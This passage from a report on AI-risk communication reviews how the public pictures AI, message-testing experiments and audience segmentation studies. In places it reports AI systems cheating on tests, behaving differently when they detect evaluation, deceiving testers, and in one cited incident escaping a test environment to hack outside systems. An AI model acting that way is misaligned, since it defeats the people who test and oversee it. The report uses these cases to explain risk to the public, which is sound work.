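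The last step is to test the draft on readers and revise it. When Morgan and colleagues compared their radon brochures with the agency's, readers of each recalled simple facts about equally well, but readers of the new ones were better at working out what a homeowner should do. A quiz that tested only recall would not have shown the improvement.

The method is slow, and it is harder to apply to AI than to radon. Experts agree about how radon behaves, but they disagree about some of the most important links on any map of AI risk, so a communicator has to mark those links as disputed. AI also changes quickly, and interviews from 2023 would not cover much of what people now see chatbots do.

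### How people picture a language model

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with a metaphor for how AI works. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine, at 9%. Others included a thief, a friend and a chef who combines ingredients.

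No single picture came close to a majority, so there is no single "public's view" of AI for a writer to correct. The metaphors also made AI sound more human-like over the period, by 34% on the researchers' measure.

For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed people in the United States and India and watched them use chatbots to follow the news. The interviewees had no clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does, so they talked about it "thinking" and "reading". Some meant these words only as shorthand, but interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and therefore that its answer matched them. One interviewee in India called chatbots "nothing but a library".

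That supports Mishra's worry, in *How do people think AI works?*, that people who think a chatbot looks up answers will trust it too much. To them, an error looks like a mistake in a source, when the chatbot may have introduced it while composing the answer.

The same behaviour can also seem technical to one person and deliberate to another. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that some users took a chatbot's flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them, while others said it was only predicting text.

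Experience appears to affect how people interpret a chatbot's nonsensical replies. In research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, described in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), people who had studied computer science or used chatbots heavily saw such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the system had acted of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and the experience left them with a general fear of AI.

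A campaigner who wanted only to frighten novices could show them a strange AI transcript. But their fear would come from thinking the machine had come alive, and it might vanish as soon as someone explained the error.

### One claim and three readers

The three readers below react to the claim that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Two of them hold the most common wrong beliefs from the Searchlight quiz, about rules and about stored answers. The third knows that developers train AI systems. Their reactions are guesses based on those beliefs, and interviews could prove them wrong.

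| What the reader believes | What the claim seems to mean | The obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers wrote the system's rules | Someone made a mistake in the code or put in a bad rule on purpose | Find the rule and delete it |
| The system looks up stored answers | The database contains false or biased entries, since a database can't have goals | Clean up the database |
| Developers trained the system | Training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted | Improve the training and check the results |

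The first two readers might agree with the claim and tell a pollster that they are worried. Their mistake matters when they decide what should happen next. If unwanted behaviour came from a faulty rule, a company could safely release a system and correct the rule when somebody complained. Testing before release would then seem less urgent than it is.

The third reader is in a better position but may have other misconceptions, such as that a system that only predicts the next word can't pursue a goal. Lin accepts that current language models predict text, but points out that a product can treat the model's output as an instruction, carry it out and feed the result back to the model. This loop lets the system make a series of decisions, although each step is still a prediction.

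Safety training changes the same internal numbers that hold a model's knowledge and skills. Lin therefore also rejects the idea, which this reader may hold, that it is a filter fitted over a neutral machine. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political subjects. Separate filters in the official app cause some of this avoidance, but some of it is in the model itself, and outside groups have had to retrain or edit the model to change it.

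### A version for all three

An explanation has to replace the first two pictures. If it only says that they are wrong, the readers have nothing to put in their place and may fall back on a machine with a mind of its own. It must also avoid saying anything that the third reader knows to be false. Here is one attempt:

> Some older chatbots followed rules that programmers wrote, but today's AI systems first learn patterns from a huge amount of text. They can look things up, but they put each answer together themselves. Their makers then give them practice tasks and score the results, and the systems become more likely to do whatever scored well. Sometimes the score misses what the makers wanted. For example, a system scored on whether its software passes a set of tests may learn to cheat on the tests instead of writing software that works. Researchers have seen AI systems do this. Nobody told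 the system to cheat, it needs no feelings to do so, and there is no single line of code to delete. The makers can train it again, but the new score may miss something too. They also check systems before release, but some systems behave differently when they detect a test. These problems become more dangerous when people let AI systems act for them, for example by sending emails or moving money.

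The opening contrast resembles one in a script from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which tells viewers that earlier chatbots followed strict rules while current models learned from text. The contrast acknowledges what the first reader has right. The fourth sentence does the same for the second reader, who may well have watched a chatbot search the web.

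The explanation uses the example of cheating on a test because everybody understands it. The example also shows the first reader why no programmer needs to have made a mistake or meant harm. The sentence "It needs no feelings" is for readers who might otherwise conclude that the system is rebellious.

The third reader learns nothing from the first paragraph but can read it in a few seconds. The second paragraph is more useful to that reader because it describes a way training can go wrong and says that researchers have seen it happen. A reader who wants to know how often it happens will need a longer text.

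The explanation describes a system that has learned to get a high score in the wrong way, without using the word "goal". Lin recommends keeping words such as "belief" and "desire" for carefully defined uses, and "goal" needs the same care. A writer who needs the word later can define a system's "goal" as whatever result its behaviour tends to bring about.

Nobody has tested this passage, and its writer is subject to the curse of knowledge. A communicator could show it to a dozen people and ask what the makers should do about the cheating. Anyone who suggests finding the bad instruction still thinks the system follows written rules. If someone says the system wanted to trick its makers because it resented them, the passage has created a new misconception.

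### What to keep and what to leave out

A warning about unintended goals depends on four facts:

1. Developers train AI systems and don't write out their behaviour as rules.
2. Training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want.
3. Checks before release can miss the difference.
4. People increasingly let these systems take actions as well as answer questions.

Without the first fact, readers will think the problem is an ordinary bug. Without the second, they have no reason to expect it, and without the third, they will wonder why the makers don't just test for it. The fourth explains why the problem could do more harm than a bad answer on a screen.

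These facts show how the danger could arise, but not how likely it is to become a catastrophe. A writer arguing that AI could cause human extinction needs further steps, and will lose some readers at each one.

This warning can leave out much of what an AI course would teach first. Readers don't need to know what a neural network is, how many internal numbers a model has, or what the training methods are called. They don't even need to know that a chatbot predicts the next word, although it counted as the right answer on the Searchlight quiz. That fact is a distraction here because it can suggest that the system is too simple to cause trouble. In a warning about made-up answers, it would be one of the first things to explain.

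## What experiments show about AI risk messages and different audiences

Teaching experiments found that one method can work better for novices and another for advanced learners, but warnings about AI might not follow this pattern. To find out, researchers need to test at least two messages on at least two groups of people. Researchers who test a single message can normally show only that some people respond more strongly than others, while those who test several on an undivided audience can show only which works best on average. Few experiments on AI risk have compared both messages and groups, and even fewer have grouped people by what they know.

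### A public talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Two Harvard organizations and the Harvard Book Store hosted the event.

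Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared anonymous polls taken before and after a public discussion. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both polls. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

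| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The groups started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the event. The simplest explanation is that people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. But 19 of the 29 people who raised their estimates had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments, because there were many more such people at the event.

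The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, too few to establish a real fall. If everyone who changed their answer was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down one time in four. A real fall would matter because a communicator who wanted to raise concern would then do better to leave experts out. Even a study of one message could detect this kind of crossover, where speaking works better for some audiences and staying silent works better for others.

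The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and their median estimate beforehand was already about 50%. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. The speaker and the interviewer wrote the study. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when having just heard many new arguments might have led them to underestimate what they knew before.

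People in this study rated how much they had heard about arguments for existential risk, so even a larger and more careful version would not have measured technical knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. An engineer who trains language models could therefore belong in the top row of the table. The Harvard results suggest that an argument moves people more when it is new to them, but they don't show whether a plainer or more technical talk would have suited anyone better.

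### Choosing between six themes

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 US adults online to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

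Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

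This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important. But it only compares messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to sign a petition. A low rank therefore can't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". They also had no control group, didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after, and didn't report whether anyone signed anything.

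The paper's abstract also overstates how consistent the ranking was by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". That theme ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The themes of jobs and children still outperformed it in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues write that people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to the theme of inequality. This could mean that inequality was the group's favourite theme, in which case a campaign could gain by sending them a different message from the one it sends everyone else. It could also mean only that they liked the theme more than other age groups did. Either way, the difference would relate to the topic and the reader's age, not to the reader's knowledge of AI.

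With three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can change a theme's score. A first-person line about an AI therapist did so poorly that it pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. The existential risk messages may have included a similarly weak line, or the theme may be less compelling.

The focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning theme would mobilise people. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win a comparison of this kind but lead more people to retrain than to act politically.

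### Company leaders and a real incident

The US opinion-research firm Engagious divided its audience by politics in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it.

The first script, tested in late July, supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an AI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives.

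Engagious recommends a single narrative for everyone, although the first round alone might suggest that liberals and conservatives need different messages. Liberals would need their own version only if they found the leaders' warnings more persuasive than the incident, and Engagious reports no sign of that.

The evidence is thin because Engagious' summary omits the number of participants, the scores and the sponsor. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. The second version included an acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped.

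Appeals to authority also did poorly in an earlier survey, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Members of the US public read various arguments that AI is dangerous, and the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising their estimates of the risk, although people who warn about AI often use it. The messages about climate consensus also did little to make people more worried.

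Another advantage of using a real incident with a mixed audience is that it can be told as a story. Listeners don't need to know how training works to understand that a system got out of where its makers had put it, but they may need to know more to judge whether the incident is evidence of a wider problem.

### Fear, hope and individual victims

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether a short text or video could change people's views at all. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis showed news articles or videos about AI and extinction to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the risk, ran the study itself and used no control group.

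An Oxford master's student who posts as Johanna ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans, funded by Lightspeed Grants. Participants read a fearful article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The fearful article increased perceived risk and support for a pause in AI development the most. Average support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. The best tone may therefore depend on what the communicator wants to achieve, even with a single audience.

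Stories about individuals can also raise concern more than statistics do. For an honours thesis described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. All the stories increased concern, and those about one victim increased it slightly more than those about the scale of the problem. Warnings about extinction can't describe real victims, but the most compelling story was an invented one about a future victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI.

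These studies measured people's responses soon after they read a text, which usually included no counterarguments. In the AI Impacts survey, adding counterarguments reversed the average effect on people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts suggested that future surveys answer each counterargument, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of seeing that someone disagrees. A campaign's readers will encounter people who disagree, so tests of unopposed messages probably overstate a message's effect.

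### Experiments that measured something like knowledge

The closest thing to a direct test of tailoring messages by knowledge is a University of Augsburg study, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026). The researchers ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025. Before collecting the data, they predicted that people's "AI competence" would change how they responded to different messages.

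In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Each version of the article emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot in human-like, machine-like or neutral terms. When the terms were neutral, the progress version led to more trust in AI than the risk version, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. When they were human-like or machine-like, the difference almost disappeared.

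People with higher competence trusted AI more whichever version they read, but the version affected their trust about as much as it affected everyone else's. The estimated change in the framing effect for each extra point of competence was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.14. There was no sign of a crossover, in which more competent readers would trust AI more after the risk version than after the progress version.

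In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages before talking to a chatbot about another subject. The framing had no reliable direct effect on their trust in the chatbot, and competence again made no reliable difference to how people responded.

The results are evidence against the idea that people who are more comfortable with AI need a different framing, but they leave mostly open whether people with more technical knowledge do. The competence index averages attitudes to AI, self-rated AI literacy and use of AI, so an enthusiastic user who wrongly thinks a chatbot looks up stored answers could score high. The researchers also varied the framing of the text rather than its difficulty, and they measured opinions of AI as a source of scientific information, not concern about its risks.

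Careless answering may have hidden some differences too. About three-quarters of participants gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. The researchers had planned to exclude these participants, but relaxed the rule before analysing the data because it would have removed most of the sample.

In Georgiadis's study, people with a bachelor's degree raised their estimates of the risk by about three percentage points more than people with other levels of education. The comparison group includes people with higher degrees as well as people with none, so the result is at most a small difference in the size of the response and isn't evidence that more education makes people easier to persuade.

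Experiments may also exclude the people who would benefit most from a plain version. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read about AI and tested their comprehension after each article. They dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right, which reduced the responses from 900 to 815. This is a sensible way to remove people who didn't read the text, but it also removes those who read it and couldn't follow it.

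Most of the remaining participants read neutral articles that described AI in either human-like or non-human terms. For example, one version mentioned how language models "think", while the other mentioned only their mechanisms. The wording made almost no difference to people's views. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe and came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But their views on whether humans might lose control of AI didn't clearly change.

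Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That seems right for the wording they tested, but difficulty could still matter. Both versions of each article contained the same information, and they analysed answers only from people who had shown they could understand it.

### An explanation that calmed people down

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested explanations of what AI is. The research involved 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024 and combined interviews, focus groups and survey experiments (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

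The main recommendation of FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't conscious as humans are. Some interviewees and focus-group members had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and began to talk about AI as something humans can control.

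FrameWorks considers this a success because it wants people to pay attention to biased data and social injustice instead of what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". But a system doesn't have to be conscious to do something its makers didn't intend. The explanation removed a bad reason for fearing a takeover without giving people any evidence about whether one could happen. It could leave people reassured by the mistaken belief that only a conscious system can do things its makers didn't intend.

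The result shows that a simple explanation can change which risks people take seriously, and why communicators can't judge an explanation only by whether it raises or lowers concern. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) puts explanation first in its checklist for any communication about AI, whatever the audience. The choice of explanation matters a great deal because novices may have nothing to compare it with.

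A plain explanation can also raise concern. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Both this article and the FrameWorks definition were meant for ordinary readers, but they had opposite effects because they explained different things.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

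Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain.

Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much impact they would have.

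In the two experiments that asked about capability, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower any of the ratings of immediate harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose slightly, which could easily be chance.

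People also still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate about these risks shouldn't be "either-or".

These are average results for people who saw a few headlines once. They don't rule out distraction in a smaller group, such as people who had never heard of either kind of risk. They also don't show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions. For example, a minister worried about both biased hiring software and extinction may have time to write only one bill this year.

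How people talk about extinction may also matter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects much of the distraction argument. It accepts that a warning could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly plays down current harms, but communicators can avoid all three.

### Which harm to put first

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns should lead with familiar harms. They believe people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They also make a political argument that doesn't depend on the psychology. AI ranks low on the public's list of problems, and they think politicians won't stand up to the AI industry until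 voters care more about the issue.

Concern about chatbots and children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for companies. Those measures could later help prevent catastrophes too. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that politicians might go no further than age limits for chatbots.

The main objection is that readers will learn about the harm that comes first and may never hear about the worst one. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, responds to an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. It applies a basic principle of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. People can't apply that principle to a risk no one has explained to them.

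They may also ask for the wrong remedy. Someone who has heard only about unemployment could reasonably support retraining, benefits or a tax on automation, but none of these would stop a company from releasing a system that deceives its testers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* discusses the Center for AI Safety's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison may provoke a backlash, but it could also keep readers from thinking the warning is only about something like job loss.

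Starting with familiar harms may make existential risk harder to raise. When FrameWorks introduced examples of injustice in policing, child welfare and health care, its focus groups stopped talking about AI as an existential threat and talked about preventing those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested for the reverse effect, in which talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. Focus groups are weaker evidence than an experiment, but campaigners who expect concern about jobs to grow into concern about losing control should take this finding seriously.

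Engagious recommends a script that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves to a real incident and then to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations. This order lets listeners begin with familiar concerns and still explains the gravest risk. But Engagious expected before the research that starting with current concerns would work best, and it reports no comparison with a script that started with catastrophe, so the order is a reasonable guess that the focus groups didn't contradict.

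The better approach depends partly on the aim. In the first Engagious round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those policies may not need to persuade everyone that extinction is possible. But a communicator who wants people to make an informed judgment about existential risk has to explain it at some point. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that explaining it won't make most readers care less about present harms.

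This dispute is about which risk a message should put first, and the answer could be the same for novices and informed readers. A novice may find job loss easier to understand than loss of control, but no experiment here tested whether the better choice depends on how much readers know.

### How much of the evidence concerns technical knowledge

Very little of it does. The table shows what the researchers varied and how they divided people when they compared responses.

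| Study | What differed between messages | How it divided the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, since everyone attended one event | Self-rated familiarity with the arguments |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Topic and style of persuasion | Mainly age, sex, parenthood and vote |
| Engagious | Evidence for catastrophic risk, among other changes | Political ideology and sex |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Topic | Not divided in the main results |
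| Silva Luna and colleagues | Risk or progress, and description of the chatbot | Index of attitudes, self-rated literacy and use |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or non-human wording | Not divided in the main results |
| Existential Risk Observatory | News item or video | Education, sex and other characteristics |

None of these studies both tested participants' knowledge of AI and compared plain and technical versions of the same warning. Only Silva Luna and colleagues combined different messages with a measure that even partly reflects knowledge, and they found no crossover. The best evidence for giving informed readers a different version therefore comes from teaching experiments.

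The missing experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would test people's knowledge of AI, randomly assign them a plain or technical warning about the same risk, and then measure what they understood and how worried they were. The most important comparison would be between informed readers who got the plain warning and informed readers who got the technical one.

Finding enough informed readers would be the expensive part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small advantage for the technical version (0.2 standard deviations), researchers would need about 780 informed readers, 390 for each version. If 24% of adults counted as informed, the share who scored high in the Bryson Gillette survey, researchers would have to test about 3,300 people to find that many, or nearly 16,000 if only 5% counted.

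## Sorting the public into audiences and reaching each one

An organisation that publishes a warning about AI can rarely test its readers' knowledge first, as researchers can before an experiment. To send different versions to different people, it has to know what groups the public contains, which group each reader belongs to, and where to find each group. Segmentation is the usual way to look for the groups. *Communicating ocean and human health connections* calls writing for a general public "a losing strategy", because a message that appeals to one group can upset another.

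### How researchers find the groups

Researchers group people by their answers to a survey, so the questions chosen at the start largely determine the groups. A survey about fears will produce groups that differ in fear. Researchers who want groups that differ in knowledge have to include a test of knowledge.

A computer then groups people with similar answers. In k-means, a common form of cluster analysis, the researchers choose the number of groups. The program places that many centres among the respondents, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. It will return five groups if the researchers choose five, even if opinions vary smoothly and form no distinct groups.

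Latent class analysis assumes instead that the population contains hidden groups, and that members of each group have their own probability of giving each answer. If π(k) is the share of people in group k, and ρ(k) is the probability that a member of that group gives a particular answer, then:

**Probability of a set of answers** = Σ π(k) × ρ(k) for question 1 × ρ(k) for question 2 × …

The program finds the group shares and answer probabilities that best fit the survey, then estimates which group each person belongs to. Suppose 40% of people are in a worried group and 60% in a relaxed one. Worried people have a 90% chance of saying that AI is moving too fast and an 80% chance of saying that it will destroy jobs. For relaxed people, the chances are 30% and 40%. Worried people who say both make up 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 28.8% of the population, and relaxed people who say both make up 0.6 × 0.3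 × 0.4 = 7.2%. Someone who says both has an 80% chance of belonging to the worried group. Researchers would normally put such a person in that group, and would be wrong about one in five of them.

Adding groups always lets the model fit the answers better, so researchers use scores that penalise extra groups. These scores don't always identify a best number of groups. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied latent class analysis to nine questions that 5,255 US adults had answered for Pew in August 2024. Their main score kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried. They chose four because the improvements were getting smaller and the five-group version included a group with only 1.5% of the sample. These reasons are sensible, but another team could have defended a different number.

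Finally, the researchers describe and name each group, and pick a few questions that can sort new people into the groups. A name like "Alarmed Populist" makes a group sound more uniform than it is. The label describes the average of many people who differ from each other.

### The Six Americas of climate opinion

The best-known model for this work is the Six Americas, from researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed 2,164 US adults in autumn 2008 about their beliefs, behaviour and policy preferences on global warming (*Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns*, 2011). Latent class analysis of 36 variables produced six groups, ranging from 7% to 33% of adults: Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. Concern falls steadily from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. *Increasing belief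 but issue fatigue*, a study of similar groups in Australia, notes that people at both ends are nonetheless more engaged with the subject than those in the middle.

Maibach and colleagues also made questionnaires for sorting new people into the groups. A 36-question version put 91% of people in the same group as the full analysis did, and a 15-question version put 84%. Later researchers reduced the questionnaire to four questions, about how important the issue is to people, how worried they are about it, how much they think it will harm them, and how much they think it will harm future generations. *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds* reports that the share of people in each group was about the same whether the questions said "climate change" or "global warming".

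The shares can still change quickly. In the American surveys, the Alarmed fell from 18% of adults in late 2008 to 10% in January 2010, and the Dismissive rose from 7% to 16%. A campaign that relied on the original figures would have been out of date in little more than a year. Groups drawn up for one subject also may not work for another. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* found that climate sceptics can be enthusiastic about vaccines, so the climate groups may not predict views on AI.

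*The Five Canadas of Climate Change*, which divides Canadians into five groups, reports that researchers have adapted the Six Americas for India, Germany, Singapore and several other countries. These adaptations show that people find the method useful, but not that it has made communication more effective. Showing that would require comparing messages across the groups.

*A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change* (Myers, Nisbet and colleagues, 2012) tested three messages on Americans from all six groups, presenting climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. Across the groups, the health message was the most likely to produce emotions that favour action, such as hope. The security message may have backfired among the Doubtful and Dismissive. Dividing the audience was worthwhile because it identified a good message for everyone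 and a risk in one of the alternatives, but it didn't show that each group needed its own message.

### Five groups in California

The research organisation Diffusion applied the same approach to AI in its *California AI Compass*. It surveyed 1,400 Californian adults between 29 April and 8 May 2025 and divided them into five groups. The literacy column gives Diffusion's own descriptions.

| Group | Share | View of AI's future | AI literacy | Want strong laws | Would trust companies |
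|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% excited | Highest in practical use | 48% | 37% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% excited | Highest overall | 70% | 24% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 75% concerned | Moderate exposure | 81% | 9% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 96% concerned | "Lowest" | 82% | 6% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 63% concerned | "Very low" | 69% | 17% |

Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators are each about two-thirds men, and many in both groups work in technology. They differ mainly over what government should do. Pragmatic Skeptics are the youngest group and Alarmed Populists the oldest, and women are the majority in both. Only 41% of Alarmed Populists have ever used a popular language model. The Cautiously Disengaged are the least sure of their views.

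The two groups with the highest AI literacy both prefer strong laws to trusting companies, Market Optimists by 11 points and Hopeful Regulators by 46. Therefore, a campaigner who knew only that someone was familiar with AI would have a poor idea of how much regulation that person wanted.

This finding is weaker evidence than it looks against using knowledge to choose an argument. Diffusion's literacy score averages eight ratings of how familiar people feel with AI, so it measures subjective knowledge. Diffusion also grouped people by their values and attitudes, so the groups were bound to differ in attitude. The finding also has no bearing on how technical an explanation should be, because Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators might follow the same technical explanation equally well and then disagree about what to do.

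Another part of the survey better shows what people understand. Diffusion asked respondents to describe AI to a friend who knew little about it, then sorted the metaphors they used. Among Pragmatic Skeptics, 52% described a machine, compared with 25% of Market Optimists. Almost as many Market Optimists (23%) described something like a body or a mind, such as "a brain just like ours inside a computer". Market Optimists were less likely to describe a machine even though more of them had used a popular language model (87%, compared with 58% of Pragmatic Skeptics). Alarmed Populists drew most often on myth and science fiction.

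Diffusion's judgment shaped the groups at several points. It tried four, five and six clusters, and chose five partly for their relevance to policy. It also looked for profiles a campaign would want to find, such as "base support" and "strong opposition". Descriptions of the groups also vary. Diffusion's report gives the Cautiously Disengaged the lowest civic engagement of any group, but its lead author calls them "civically engaged in general" and makes disengagement from AI their distinguishing feature (Stone, 2025, *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*).

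The study also came from one side of the debate over regulation. Diffusion's partners included TechEquity Collaborative, which campaigns for regulation of the technology industry, and the report calls the industry's message the "opponent" message. The questions may still be fair, but a group that opposed regulation would probably have divided the public differently.

### How the Californian groups reacted to messages

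Respondents heard five messages and moved a slider to show their approval as they listened. The message with the highest approval overall, "Fair Costs, Shared Gains", began with rising prices, blamed companies that use AI and personal data to push prices up, and called for a law on fair pricing. It rated highest in every group except Market Optimists, who preferred the industry's message, "Trust Innovators".

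One message was therefore the favourite of groups that make up 86% of adults. Market Optimists preferred a different message, but a campaign for regulation can't use it because it argues against regulation. Approval ratings also overstate agreement. Alarmed Populists gave the industry's message a rating of 72%, although only 6% of them would trust companies to innovate responsibly.

A more useful crossover appeared when Diffusion asked how important it was for America to advance AI. Across all respondents, the share who called it important exceeded the share who didn't by 20 points. This margin was 35 points when the question included "before China does". Mentioning China raised the margin by 41 points among Alarmed Populists but lowered it by 33 among Market Optimists. Someone promoting AI development could therefore mention China to most people but not to Market Optimists. By the formula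 for the gain from tailoring, this would raise the overall margin by at least 0.14 × 33, or about 4.6 points, compared with mentioning China to everyone.

This is one of the few signs in AI research that different groups need different framings. But it rests on only about 200 Market Optimists, and the question promotes AI rather than warning about it. The groups also differ in attitude, so even a firm result wouldn't show that people with more knowledge need a separate version.

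### Six groups in Britain

YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults for Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* between late November and mid-December 2025. The project's website names the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, as its partner. This time Diffusion used latent class analysis and found six groups.

| Group | Share | Have used AI tools | Concerned about AI's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% |
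| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% |

The British groups resemble the Californian ones partly by design. Diffusion reports a close match, but it also kept the same structure and split the disengaged group in two.

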